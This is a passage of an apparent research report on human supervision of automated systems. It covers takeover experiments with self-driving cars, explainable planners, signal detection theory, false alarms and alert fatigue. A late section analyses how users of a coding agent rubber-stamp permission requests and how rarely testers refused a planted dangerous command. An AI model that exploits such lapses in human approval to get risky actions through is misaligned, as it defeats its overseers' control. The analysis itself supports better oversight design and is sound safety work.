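Whether the hazard was in view mattered far more than any display. If drivers took over in 75 per cent of the occluded events, odds nine times as high would mean they took over in about 96 per cent of the visible ones. The extra 1.06 seconds is also large, because drivers took over only 1.1 seconds before the collision on average. But the visible and occluded hazards occurred in different scenes, three of each, and a construction site on a straight road may be easier to deal with than a pedestrian on a bend, whether or not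 an obstacle hides them.

The displays may work differently for hidden and visible hazards. While the pedestrian is still behind the advertising board, even a perfect detector would not draw a box, so a missing box can reveal a failure only after the pedestrian has stepped out, when there is little time left. The planned path could help earlier, because a path that makes no allowance for the board shows the driver that she should be careful there. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the displays helped more with hidden hazards than with visible ones, since they had too few participants.

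The study also had only a 43 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the displays themselves, so the absence of a significant direct effect on takeovers is weak evidence that displays do not help. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jung and colleagues in which projecting the planned path onto the windscreen improved drivers' responses to silent failures.

### What the awareness ratings can explain

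Wang and colleagues argue that the displays raised drivers' awareness, which made takeovers more successful. Their path analysis, a statistical method for splitting an effect into steps, found a significant indirect effect on success for all three displays. This evidence is less convincing than it seems, because drivers rated their awareness after the takeover. A driver who has just avoided a pedestrian has more reason to think she knew what was going on than one who has just hit a pedestrian. Success may therefore have raised the ratings, rather than awareness leading to success. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

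For the boxes, the direct and indirect estimates add up to 0.44 in the model's units, almost all of it indirect. For the planned path, the indirect estimate of 0.33 and the direct estimate of −0.34 cancel out. The direct estimates are too uncertain to show that the path did any harm, but on these figures it did not make takeovers more successful overall. It did increase drivers' trust in the car, which would fail six times during the experiment.

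The paper also contradicts itself about driving at night. In its results, awareness was lower at night than by day, but its discussion states that drivers reported higher awareness at night and attributes this to extra vigilance. Drivers may well have been more on guard at night, since they tensed their muscles in preparation more often. However, the awareness ratings do not support the vigilance explanation, and drivers took over much less successfully in the dark.

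### Seventy records short

With 48 drivers and six events each, the study should have produced 288 records. The paper's data summary covers 218, of which 186 had a successful takeover and 32 did not. It contains no explanation of what happened to the other 70.

The statistical models do not seem to have the same gap. A repeated-measures model uses roughly one degree of freedom for each participant's average, so 288 records from 48 people would leave about 240. The paper reports 235 to 239 for these tests, which is more than 218 records, the number in the summary, would allow. The most likely explanation is that the models used all or nearly all of the events and the summary used a subset, perhaps those with complete brain and muscle recordings. This is a guess that only the researchers can confirm.

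The missing records matter most for the overall success rate. The rate was 85 per cent among the 218 recorded events. It would have been 65 per cent if none of the 70 missing events had ended in a takeover, and 89 per cent if all of them had. The comparison between visible and occluded hazards is probably more reliable, because the difference is large and the model behind it appears to cover more of the data.

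### A planner with named concepts

A driver who sees that a box is missing knows that something is wrong with what the car has detected, but she learns less about why the car behaves as it does. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) describes a display built to explain the car's behavior, which the team tried in a real car. The team came mainly from MIT and Motional, one of the companies that answered Senator Markey.

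The researchers worked on the planner, the part of the driving software that uses the perception software's list of objects to choose a path. The planner generates 146 possible paths. A neural network turns each path and the scene around it into a set of numbers, z, and a final layer, R, converts z into a score for how closely the path resembles human driving. The car follows the highest-scoring path.

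Kenny and colleagues replaced the final layer with two layers. The first, C, rates a few named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The second, R′, computes the score from those ratings alone, so the score changes from R(z) to R′(C(z)). A high rating for "approaching stopped vehicle" therefore helps determine the path. In simulated tests, the modified planner drove about as well as the original.

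The team then ran the car on a private track with a safety driver at the wheel and the concept ratings displayed on a dashboard. Three unplanned surprises occurred.

| What the car did | The driver's first guess | What the display showed | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped repeatedly just before a passenger pick-up zone | The zone made it stop | A high rating for "close to another vehicle" | The driver moved the car away from some parked cars, and it drove on |
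| Stopped beside a traffic cone | The cone made it stop | A peak in "approaching stopped vehicle", with no vehicle there | The team removed the cone, and the car stopped in the same place |
| Stopped safely for a cyclist | The car was dealing with the cyclist | A rating below 1 per cent for "close to cyclist" | The driver started later tests at lower speeds |

The cone test is good evidence because it directly ruled out the driver's explanation. The evidence from the pick-up zone is somewhat weaker. There the team used a different version of the software, which rated the concepts alongside the planner without feeding them into the score, so the rating could have been a by-product of the situation rather than a cause of the stop. Moving the car supported the new explanation, but it also changed the car's position relative to everything else.

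### A cyclist the planner never received

The cyclist incident is the most instructive for silent failures because the car stopped every time, giving no hint of a fault. Kenny and colleagues later found that the perception software had detected the cyclist, but that nobody had set up the planner to receive data about cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate backup system had braked when a collision was imminent.

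A driver who judged the car by its behavior would have grown more confident with each test. Boxes like those in Wang's experiment would also have reassured the driver, because the perception software had detected the cyclist and the display would have drawn a box around him. Only a display of what reached the planner could reveal this fault. To monitor the whole system, a supervisor would need to see what the software has detected, what it has used and what it plans to do, and compare all three with the street.

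The rating would presumably have been low for almost any cyclist, though, because the concept layer hardly ever identified cyclists correctly in tests on held-out data. It reflected a permanent weakness of this planner, and the driver could not have used it to tell which cyclist was in danger. Even to discover the weakness, the driver had to notice that a number had stayed near zero when it should have risen. Someone with seven tiles would probably find that harder than noticing a label appear.

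The other concepts were unreliable as well. When the software applied a concept to a scene, the concept fitted only 23 per cent of the time on average (its precision), although the software found 77 per cent of the scenes in which a concept did apply. Kenny and colleagues argue that inaccurate concepts can be especially useful, because they show where the planner has misread a situation. For example, "approaching stopped vehicle" misdescribed the street beside the cone but correctly explained why the car stopped.

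This defence holds if the supervisor reads each concept as information about the planner, but a supervisor who reads it as information about the street will be wrong most of the time. The names may also be inexact, because training pushes the layer both to match a label such as "close to another vehicle" and to pass on whatever the next layer uses to choose a path. With precision this low, a concept may stand for something broader than its name, and the supervisor would then get an explanation that is only roughly true.

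### Awareness in replays

To test the display on more people, Kenny and colleagues showed replays of the track incidents to nine Motional employees and 30 members of the public, first without the concepts and then with them. Understanding improved for eight of the nine employees and 27 of the 30 members of the public. No group watched the replays twice without the concepts, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the replays a second time.

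For a larger study, they used a version of SAGAT and recordings from public roads in Las Vegas. They recruited 100 people online and analysed the answers of 99. Each person watched six clips in which the car did something surprising, such as stopping for no visible reason, and six in which it did not. One group saw the concepts, and the other saw speed and steering data. After each clip, the screen went black and participants answered six yes-or-no questions, four about perception, one about comprehension and one about projection.

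| Level of awareness | Effect of the concepts, surprising clips | Effect of the concepts, unsurprising clips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Comprehension | 0.996 | −0.51 |
| Projection | 0.61 | −0.14 |

The figures are differences between the two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. An effect of 0.61 means that an average person with the concepts would predict the car's behaviour better than about 73 per cent of those without them. For perception, the share would be about 90 per cent.

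The large effect on perception is the least impressive of the three. The perception questions were about the inputs to the self-driving system, and people shown the concepts had just seen their names on the screen, while the others had seen only speed and steering. Projection is a better test because people had to say what the car would do if something were different.

For the unsurprising clips, Kenny and colleagues found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests, and they conclude that the display does no harm in routine driving. But comprehension fell by half a standard deviation, which with groups of this size gives a p-value of about 0.01 before correction, so the drop could easily be real. Even a smaller drop would matter, because supervisors spend nearly all their time watching unsurprising events.

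For safety, a person drove the car in these clips through Las Vegas while the planner ran in the background, and the researchers picked out moments when the person's driving resembled the planner's odd behaviour. The participants only watched and did not have to intervene. The study supports the claim that named concepts help people understand and predict surprising behaviour, but it did not test whether a supervisor would stop the car sooner.

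### One child in fifty warnings

In the example of the child behind the van, the system could warn the monitor whenever a clue suggests that a child may be there. Say a child steps out after one warning in fifty, and each warning slows the car enough to lose three seconds. Fifty warnings then add two and a half minutes of delay and may prevent one serious accident. Most people would think that worthwhile, so all fifty warnings were justified, but 49 of them look false to the monitor because no child stepped out.

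A supervisor can check whether an alert about a visible hazard was correct. If the system alerts her to a cyclist who then turns off, she can see that the cyclist was there and that the danger has passed. But when it alerts her to a van and nothing happens, she does not know whether a child was behind it. She therefore cannot tell a detector that correctly recognises risky places from one that sounds at random.

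Monitors will not learn quickly from experience whether the alert is useful. If a warning is right one time in fifty, 36 per cent of monitors (0.98⁵⁰) would see no child in their first fifty warnings. A monitor who started with even odds that the alert was useful could then reasonably lower her estimate to about 27 per cent, even though nothing is wrong with the alert. She would need 149 warnings to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a child step out at least once.

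An engineer has a similar difficulty, because whether an alert is false depends on what it claims.

| What the alert reports | Nobody was behind the van | A child was there but stayed put |
| --- | --- | --- |
| There is a place ahead where a child could be hidden | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| There is a child behind the van | False | Unnecessary |
| A child is about to step out | False | False |

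The monitor can check only the claim about the hidden place, since she can see the van herself. An alert that reports only this is less alarming, but it gives her fewer reasons to think the system is broken.

### Alarms with and without a visible reason

Experiments suggest that drivers' responses to needless alarms depend heavily on whether they can see a reason for them. Lees and Lee had 64 drivers meet 17 events in a simulator, five of which required them to act. One group got no alarms, and another got alarms only for those five events. A third group got the same five alarms plus twelve unnecessary ones, each for something harmless but visible, such as a car parking. The fourth group got the five alarms plus twelve false ones at random moments. Alarms were right 29 per cent of the time in both the third and fourth groups, but false alarms lowered drivers' trust and their compliance with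 later warnings, whereas unnecessary alarms strengthened both.

Naujoks and colleagues tested something closer to hidden events. Their 80 drivers met conflicts with cars, cyclists and pedestrians that were out of sight until shortly before they crossed the road. A picture on the windscreen showed what was coming and from which direction, two seconds before the driver would have to brake hard. Some drivers also heard a tone. The system was always right for some drivers, while for others 8 of its 20 warnings were wrong. The wrong warnings were either false alarms with no apparent cause or unnecessary alarms when a road user was visible, such as a pedestrian who stayed at the kerb.

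False alarms reduced compliance, but unnecessary alarms did not. The reduction appeared only among drivers who also heard the tone, which led Naujoks and colleagues to recommend less urgent warnings. However, the study split 80 drivers into seven groups, so it could have missed a reduction among drivers who received silent warnings. Drivers with any version of the system, even an unreliable one, braked earlier and had fewer near misses than drivers without one.

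The evidence is not entirely consistent. Naujoks and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Cotté and colleagues in which false and unnecessary alarms both reduced compliance, even though roadside objects could have explained the unnecessary ones.

The 49 justified warnings about a van may still do harm, even though they are unnecessary rather than false. In both experiments, drivers could see what had caused the unnecessary alarms. When a child stays behind the van, the monitor sees nothing, as Naujoks's drivers did after a false alarm. His results for false alarms are therefore probably the better guide to how she will react. Her alert would also be right only 2 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for his.

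Lees and Lee's classification supports this reading. They call an alarm unnecessary only if the driver can understand what triggered it. If the designer intended the alarm but the driver neither needs nor understands it, they call it "unappreciated". They expected such alarms to lower trust and compliance but did not test them. Kass instead calls an alarm unnecessary if the algorithm was correct but drivers responded little or not at all. This criterion works poorly for hidden events, where a lack of response may mean only that the driver could not see the reason for the alarm.

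Outlining the pushchair would at least give the monitor a visible reason for the warning. If a camera at the junction or another car has an image of the child, showing it to the monitor for a second would make the hidden hazard visible.

### When the alert shares the fault

None of this helps if the alert system does not detect the problem. In Wang's experiment, the system issued no takeover request because its software misperceived the road. Wang and colleagues cite the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, as a real case in which the driver's unawareness of the danger made a perception failure worse.

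The problem is a matter of logic, and a more sensitive alarm cannot solve it. Suppose that the perception software reports either "pedestrian" or "clear", and that the alert depends only on this report. When the software misses a pedestrian, it reports "clear", just as it does on an empty road. The alert system receives the same input in both cases, so

probability of an alert when the software misses a pedestrian = probability of an alert when it correctly reports an empty road.

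To warn of 90 per cent of missed pedestrians, the alert would have to sound on 90 per cent of empty roads.

Real software usually has more than two possible outputs. If it reports lower confidence when it misses a pedestrian than when the road is empty, low confidence can trigger an alert. The alert will still miss cases in which the software is wrong but reports high confidence, and in those cases the car is also least likely to slow down by itself.

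An alert can report a fault when it has information that the fault has not corrupted. In Kenny's car, for example, the planner had no data about the cyclist, but the perception software did. A system that compared the planned path with the detected objects could have warned the driver well before the backup brake had to act. If the perception software had missed the cyclist too, the comparison would have found nothing in the planned path.

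To catch errors of perception, the system needs a second source, such as another type of sensor or a separately developed detector. How much this helps depends on how often both fail together. Suppose the main software misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the second detector misses one in 100. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian about once in 100,000 cases. But if one in ten of the main software's misses has a cause that also makes the second detector fail, such as glare or a kind of clothing absent from both sets of training data, both will miss about one pedestrian in 9,000. That is about 11 times as often as designers would expect if they assumed independent errors, and alerts that rely on the second detector will not sound in any of these cases.

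The supervisor can also serve as a second source. She classifies objects differently from the software, so she may recognise a child that it has misclassified as part of a van. She is more independent on board, where she sees the road directly, than when she monitors remotely through the car's cameras. If dirt or low sun hides the child from the camera, a remote supervisor can't see the child either.

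## False alarms and alert fatigue

A second sensor can catch pedestrians that the main software misses, but it also adds alerts. Most of these will be false alarms, even if the sensor is very good, because the events it is meant to detect are rare.

### Sensitivity and threshold

A detector converts sensor data into a score, for example of how strongly the last minute of data suggests that a car needs help. Scores are higher on average when the car does need help, but they overlap with the scores from when it doesn't. Signal detection theory describes such a detector with two numbers. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two average scores in standard deviations. The threshold is the score above which the alert sounds. An engineer can change the threshold in the settings, but needs better sensors or software to raise the sensitivity.

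If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve. Take a detector that catches 95 per cent of events and sounds in 5 per cent of the periods without one. The two z values are 1.645 and −1.645, so d′ is about 3.3. At zero a detector does no better than chance, and Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, describes 5 as nearly perfect.

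### One event in a thousand minutes

Divide each car's journey into one-minute windows, and suppose that one window in 1,000 contains an event that needs the monitor. In 1,000 windows the detector catches 0.95 events on average. It also sounds in 5 per cent of the other 999 windows, which makes about 50 false alarms. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be true, is

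0.95 / (0.95 + 49.95) = 0.019.

Seven cars produce 420 windows an hour, so the monitor gets about 21 alerts an hour. Under 2 per cent of these alerts are true, which is one every two and a half hours.

Catching the remaining 5 per cent of events would hardly change this, since the 50 false alarms would remain. For half of the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 0.1 per cent. The engineer can get half of the alerts right by raising the threshold or by building a more sensitive detector, but the two methods have very different results for the seven cars.

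| Detector | Events caught | False-alarm rate | Alerts an hour | Share of alerts that are true | Events missed in 40 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original (d′ = 3.3) | 95% | 5% | 21 | 1.9% | 0.8 |
| Same, higher threshold | 79% | 0.6% | 2.9 | 11% | 3.6 |
| Same, still higher threshold | 50% | 0.05% | 0.4 | 50% | 8.4 |
| More sensitive (d′ = 4.75) | 95% | 0.095% | 0.8 | 50% | 0.8 |

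Getty, Swets and colleagues pointed out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995) that the predictive value of a warning is often low, even when the detector is very sensitive and its threshold is very strict.

Overall accuracy does not show how often alerts are false. The original detector is right in 95 per cent of windows, but a detector that never sounded would be right in 99.9 per cent. Laboratory experiments also understate the problem, because they need frequent events to collect enough data. In an example from Schuler, 40 of 100 trials contain a signal, and a mediocre detector with an 80 per cent hit rate and a 40 per cent false-alarm rate still has a predictive value of 57 per cent. With one event in 1,000, the same detector's alerts would be right 0.2 per cent of the time. Most of the experiments on how people respond to false alarms therefore used alerts that were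 far more likely to be right than the monitor's 21 an hour.

### What counts as fatigue

Alert fatigue is a weaker or slower response to alerts, caused by repeated exposure to alerts that required no action. People often use the term for any ignored alert, but a supervisor might not look at an alert for at least four other reasons.

| Reason | What has changed | What would point to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
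| Alert fatigue | She notices the alert but checks it late or carelessly | The response weakens with the number of needless alerts, although she knows how often they are true and has time to look |
| Justified distrust | She has learned that the alert is rarely worth checking | The response recovers once she learns that the detector has improved |
| Sensory habituation | The tone no longer catches her attention | A different tone restores the response |
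| Overload | She has no time to look | The response recovers when other work is taken away, and suffers even if every alert is true |
| Decline of vigilance | She has been on watch too long | She also misses events that have no alert, even after a shift with few alerts |

Fatigue and distrust are the hardest to tell apart, because both grow with experience of false alarms. One way to separate them is to inform two groups of monitors, truthfully, that 2 per cent of alerts are true, then give one group ten false alarms and the other a hundred over the same two hours. Both groups then get a true alert at a quiet moment. The second group learns almost nothing new about the detector from the extra ninety alarms, so a weaker response from that group would suggest fatigue. Changing the alert tone for half of each group would show how much of the difference was habituation.

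Whether distrust is justified depends on how long each check takes as well as on the predictive value. At a predictive value of 1.9 per cent, the monitor has to check about 54 alerts for each true one, which takes four and a half minutes at five seconds per check. Ignoring the alerts would be reasonable if an event only delayed a passenger briefly, but hardly if it injured someone.

### Crying wolf

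Shlomo Breznitz popularized the term "cry wolf" in this field with a 1984 book on the psychology of false alarms. In his experiments, he told volunteers to expect an electric shock and then called it off. When he threatened them with a shock again, they showed weaker physical signs of fear. The threat lost credibility after very few false alarms, so the effect has little to do with fatigue. Breznitz also measured fear, and a supervisor can still check an alert she no longer fears.

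Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) later measured responses directly in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*. They found that about 90 per cent of participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. The rest answered either all alarms or none. Matching is a poor strategy when there is no way to tell true alarms from false ones. If 75 per cent of alarms are true, someone who answers them all is right 75 per cent of the time, while someone who answers a random 75 per cent is right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). If she matched at the monitor's predictive value, she would answer about one alert in fifty and miss nearly every event.

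She doesn't have to answer blindly, though, because she can look at the tile. Schuler describes four experiments from 2014 in which Dietrich Manzey and colleagues had participants run a simulated chemical plant where between 10 and 90 per cent of alarms were true. When participants couldn't check alarms, they ignored many of those that were unlikely to be true. When they could check, they ignored far fewer, even if checking took more effort. They started ignoring alarms again when the researchers made their other task more demanding. The apparent cry-wolf effect therefore depended largely on whether people had the means and time to check.

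Schuler's own meta-analysis of 22 studies supports this. As the share of true alarms fell, participants checked alarms more often and followed them without checking less often. The two rates crossed when about 70 per cent of alarms were true. Only three of the studies reported how often people checked alarms, and all of them involved people doing two tasks in a laboratory, where no one worked with the same alarm for as long as a month.

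### False alarms, misses and the 70 per cent line

Meyer, who separated compliance from reliance, expected false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance. Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens tested this in 2006 with a simulated flight task in which participants also had to watch for system failures with the help of a detection aid. The researchers had the aid make either five false alarms or five misses. False alarms mainly hurt people's monitoring of the failures, while misses mainly hurt the other tasks, presumably because people had to keep checking the gauges themselves.

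In a 2007 experiment by Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley, misses again reduced only reliance, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. When the aid was right 60 per cent of the time and all its errors were false alarms, participants did worse on a simultaneous tracking task than people with no aid. False alarms are easier to notice than misses, which could be why they damaged confidence in the whole system.

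The harm from false alarms does not make misses preferable. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) describes experiments in which student pilots used aids that warned of conflicts with other aircraft. Schuler reports that they performed better with an aid that made four false alarms for every miss than with one that made equal numbers of each. The aids were right about 75 per cent of the time, so false alarms may do less harm when the detector is better, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

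The most quoted lower limit for an aid's reliability is about 70 per cent, from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon. They used 35 data points from 20 studies to compare how well people did with an imperfect aid and without one. A regression line through the results showed that people on average did worse with the aid than alone when its reliability was below that limit. Reliability explained 41 per cent of the variation, so the line is a rough guide even for the tasks in the review. Wickens and Colcombe noted that people may keep depending on an aid below such a limit even when they would do better to ignore it.

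The limit is of little use for rare events because reliability here means overall accuracy. The detector for the seven cars is 95 per cent accurate, well above the limit, yet 98 per cent of its alerts are false. Its sensitivity (d′) is 3.3, much higher than that of aids near the limit. Wickens and Colcombe equate 75 per cent reliability with a d′ of 1.35. The monitor might therefore benefit a great deal from the detector's alerts if she checked them all, but the review gives no way to predict whether she would.

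People can also neglect good advice even when they haven't had a long history of needless alerts. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes a test in which people made yes-or-no judgements with an aid that had a d′ of 3 and displayed a confidence level. People used the aid's advice much less efficiently than pairs of people used each other's. If signals appeared in half of the trials, an aid of that quality would be right about 93 per cent of the time, so neither fatigue nor justified distrust explains the result well. A low response rate to alerts may partly reflect people's preference for their own judgement.

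### Controllers who kept responding

Research on air traffic controllers suggests that false alarms do not always erode responses to true ones. Controllers' radar systems warn them when two aircraft are on course to come too close, and many of the warnings are false. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, analysed recorded aircraft tracks around 495 such alerts and found that 45 per cent were false, with a range of 28 to 58 per cent. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or responded to them later. A conference paper from the same year, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, gives slightly different totals (497 alerts at five facilities, 47 per cent false) and adds that losses of separation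 were no more common where there were more false alerts.

Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded because they had been following the traffic and already knew about the conflict. They rarely learned anything new from an alert and could quickly recognise a false one. But when a conflict was hard to visualise, they relied more on the alerting system and complied less with its alerts. This exception is relevant to supervisors monitoring events they cannot see.

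A comparison of five facilities could easily miss a moderate effect, and facilities differ in many ways besides their false alerts. More importantly, over half of these alerts were true. The study is good evidence that skilled people who are already watching can tolerate alerts that are wrong nearly half the time, but it doesn't show that they could tolerate alerts that are wrong 98 per cent of the time.

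*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), by contrast, warns that frequent false conflict alerts could produce a cry-wolf effect, particularly if they share a sound with other alarms. This is a prediction. The study covers 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace over 11 months, or about one a day, whereas the person monitoring seven cars would get 315 alerts in 15 hours.

### Beeps at the wrong time and beeps for nothing

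*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) compared badly timed warnings with false alarms. In the first experiment, 46 young drivers watched dashcam clips of one to five seconds, each with a real hazard, and pressed a key to show whether the hazard was on the left or the right. In most trials in one block, three short beeps sounded 0.5 or 0.25 seconds before the hazard began, as it began, or 0.1 seconds after. The beeps did not indicate which side the hazard was on.

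Drivers responded faster with the beeps at all four timings. The earliest beeps cut response times by about 400 milliseconds but lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points. One trial in five of that block had no beeps, so the warning system missed some hazards, but it never gave a false alarm.

The second experiment, with 48 new drivers, added clips without a hazard, which made up half of the total. Participants therefore first had to decide whether there was a hazard. The presence or absence of beeps correctly indicated whether a clip contained a hazard 80 per cent of the time for one group and 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, for the other. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately with the beeps than without them. A Bayesian analysis favoured the conclusion that the beeps had no effect, which is a stronger result than failing to find an effect.

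Song and Wolfe conclude that drivers tolerate mistimed and missing warnings but ignore warnings when some are false alarms. The result for the 80 per cent group is surprising. Four out of five of its beeps were true, and Bliss and colleagues found that people tend to respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true, so those drivers should have used most of the beeps.

The false alarms may not be the whole explanation, because the task also changed. Every clip in the first experiment contained a hazard, so participants could treat the beeps as a cue to respond and lose little by guessing early. In the second, they had to judge whether there was a hazard, and they took 1.67 seconds on average rather than 0.28 in the comparable condition. A beep that doesn't indicate a location is less helpful for making that judgment. The participants were also alert and had nothing else to do, and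 Song and Wolfe suggest that such warnings might help distracted drivers more.

They also propose that the number of false alarms in a session may matter more than the rate. Their drivers heard at least 20, while several simulator studies in which people kept responding had eight or fewer. If there is a limit to how many false alarms people will respond to, the monitor with seven cars could reach it within her first hour, when she would hear more than 20. This still needs to be tested in an experiment that varies the number of false alarms and keeps the rate constant.

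People sometimes use the term "alert fatigue" loosely, for reactions to very few false alarms. In *Evaluating the Impact of Warning Modalities and False Alarms*, by Alyamani, Yang and colleagues (2024), 48 drivers encountered eight jaywalking pedestrians in a half-hour simulator session. About 80 per cent of drivers with alerts stopped for a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a parked truck, compared with roughly half of those without. Each session with alerts also contained two false alarms, and the researchers report lower trust and, in some drivers, alert fatigue. Fatigue implies repeated exposure, so distrust or confusion seems a better description of a reaction to two false alarms. Since no group had alerts without false alarms, the study also cannot show how much the false alarms reduced trust.

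### Hospitals, prescriptions and security teams

Hospitals have data on alarm rates that laboratories lack. In 2014 Barbara Drew and colleagues reported that monitors for 461 patients in five intensive care units at a Californian hospital generated more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but the audible ones came to 187 per bed per day, or about 16 an hour for a nurse with two patients. The team reviewed 12,671 alarms for irregular heart rhythm and found that 89 per cent were false.

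In 2015 Christopher Bonafide and colleagues published an analysis of video recordings of nurses at a children's hospital. Eighty-seven per cent of alarms in intensive care and 99 per cent on an ordinary ward required no action. The more of these alarms a nurse had been exposed to in the previous two hours, the longer she took to respond to the next one, which is close to the definition of alert fatigue. However, unstable patients cause more alarms and more work, so overload could explain some of the delay.

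Doctors who prescribe by computer get warnings about allergies, interactions and doses. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. But an override can be the right decision. In a 2014 study of about 157,000 outpatient alerts, Karen Nanji and colleagues found that doctors had overridden 53 per cent. Reviewers judged about half of a sample of these overrides appropriate, including 92 per cent of those for allergy alerts but only 12 per cent of those for alerts about kidney function. Doctors overrode nearly four in five of both kinds of alert, so a hospital that looked only at override rates would have seen little difference between them.

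In 2017 Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied why 112 primary care clinicians overrode automated reminders. Clinicians were less likely to accept a reminder when they got more of them in one visit, and when more of them were repeats for the same patient. Overall workload made no clear difference. Responses to a newly introduced reminder did not decline over time, which is evidence against simple habituation. Repeated reminders are less informative, so clinicians may have accepted fewer of them partly out of sensible judgement.

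Figures from security operations centres, where analysts watch for attacks on computer networks, are weaker evidence. In a 2023 survey by Vectra, a company that sells detection software, 2,000 analysts reported that their teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with two thirds of them. That is about three alerts a minute around the clock, so analysts may leave alerts unanswered simply because they lack time. In interviews that Bushra Alahmadi and colleagues published in 2022, analysts attributed many supposed false positives to legitimate activity that had correctly triggered a rule. In this report's terms, those alerts were at most unnecessary, and a more accurate detector would not have removed them.

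### When users approve 97 per cent of requests

Software agents have created a new kind of alert. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Its default was to ask the user before every file change and shell command when Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an alternative in 2026. Each request in effect alerts the user that an action may need her judgement.

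Claude Code users approve nearly all permission requests. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93 per cent, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97 per cent. Anthropic attributes this to people no longer paying close attention to what they approve, which its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

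The approval rate alone cannot show that. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer who refused only dangerous requests would approve 99.9 per cent, and someone who clicked "approve" without reading would approve 100 per cent. At 97 per cent, users refuse 30 requests in every 1,000, far more than the one dangerous request in this example. They presumably refuse most of those for other reasons, such as a command that would do the wrong thing but cause no harm.

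Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, and takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely than commands. They may do so, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Rejecting a plan is a normal way for users to say what they want, whereas most commands are routine steps towards something they have already requested.

Anthropic had a research vendor measure how often people catch dangerous permission requests. The vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. This test is much better evidence of careless approval than the 97 per cent figure, because approving these commands was a mistake.

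The study is weaker evidence of fatigue. Testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue would produce such a decline, but testers missed about 83 per cent even early in a session, before many needless requests had built up, so most of the failure must have another cause. Some testers may have brought a habit of approving requests from their own work, some may not have understood the commands, and some may not have cared, since nothing of their own was at risk.

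The decline has several possible explanations. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who had already answered 50 requests may have been the fastest to click. They had probably also worked longer, so their vigilance may have declined for reasons unrelated to the requests.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison, and its article gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier in this test. Without that rate, nobody can calculate how well the classifier distinguishes dangerous commands from safe ones, because blocking 89 per cent of all commands at random would catch about as many dangerous ones. Anthropic's data from real use point in the same direction as the test, but less clearly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not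 explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in automatic mode. Users had chosen their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm.

Many users had already reduced the number of requests themselves. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Such rules can be reasonable when requests are nearly always harmless. But 43 per cent of users had rules for programs such as Python, which can do almost anything, so these rules also let through the rare command that should have been refused.

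To measure how much of this is fatigue, a researcher could place the dangerous command at a random point in each session and vary the number of harmless requests before it, while keeping the working time the same. Some participants should get a harmless but unusual command instead, to show whether people who refuse the dangerous one are reading carefully or refusing anything unfamiliar. If people who had seen five requests in an hour caught many more dangerous commands than those who had seen a hundred, asking less often would make people more likely to catch a dangerous command. If both groups caught about one in seven, asking less often would save time but leave people just as likely to approve one.

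## Automation complacency

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate and the stakes warrant. When alerts are nearly always right, a supervisor may stop looking for the problems they miss. A supervisor who gets too many needless alerts may respond to them less.

Suppose car five has stood behind the van for ten minutes, its frame never turned yellow, and the monitor didn't notice. She may have been complacent, but not necessarily. If she was helping a passenger who could not get out of car two, she was using her attention sensibly. If she was bored, her eyes may have passed over tile five without her taking anything in. Complacency is a way of behaving, and trust is an attitude that can lead to it. A monitor may trust the cars completely and still check them because her employer insists, or distrust them and have no time to check.

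Automation bias is hard to separate from complacency. It means following an automated recommendation instead of weighing the evidence oneself. For example, a supervisor might approve a path that cuts across a cyclist in plain view. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish complacency, which shows when the automation fails to give advice, from automation bias, which shows when its advice is wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review of earlier experiments, argues that the two overlap and that attention plays a central part in both.

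### How often a supervisor ought to look

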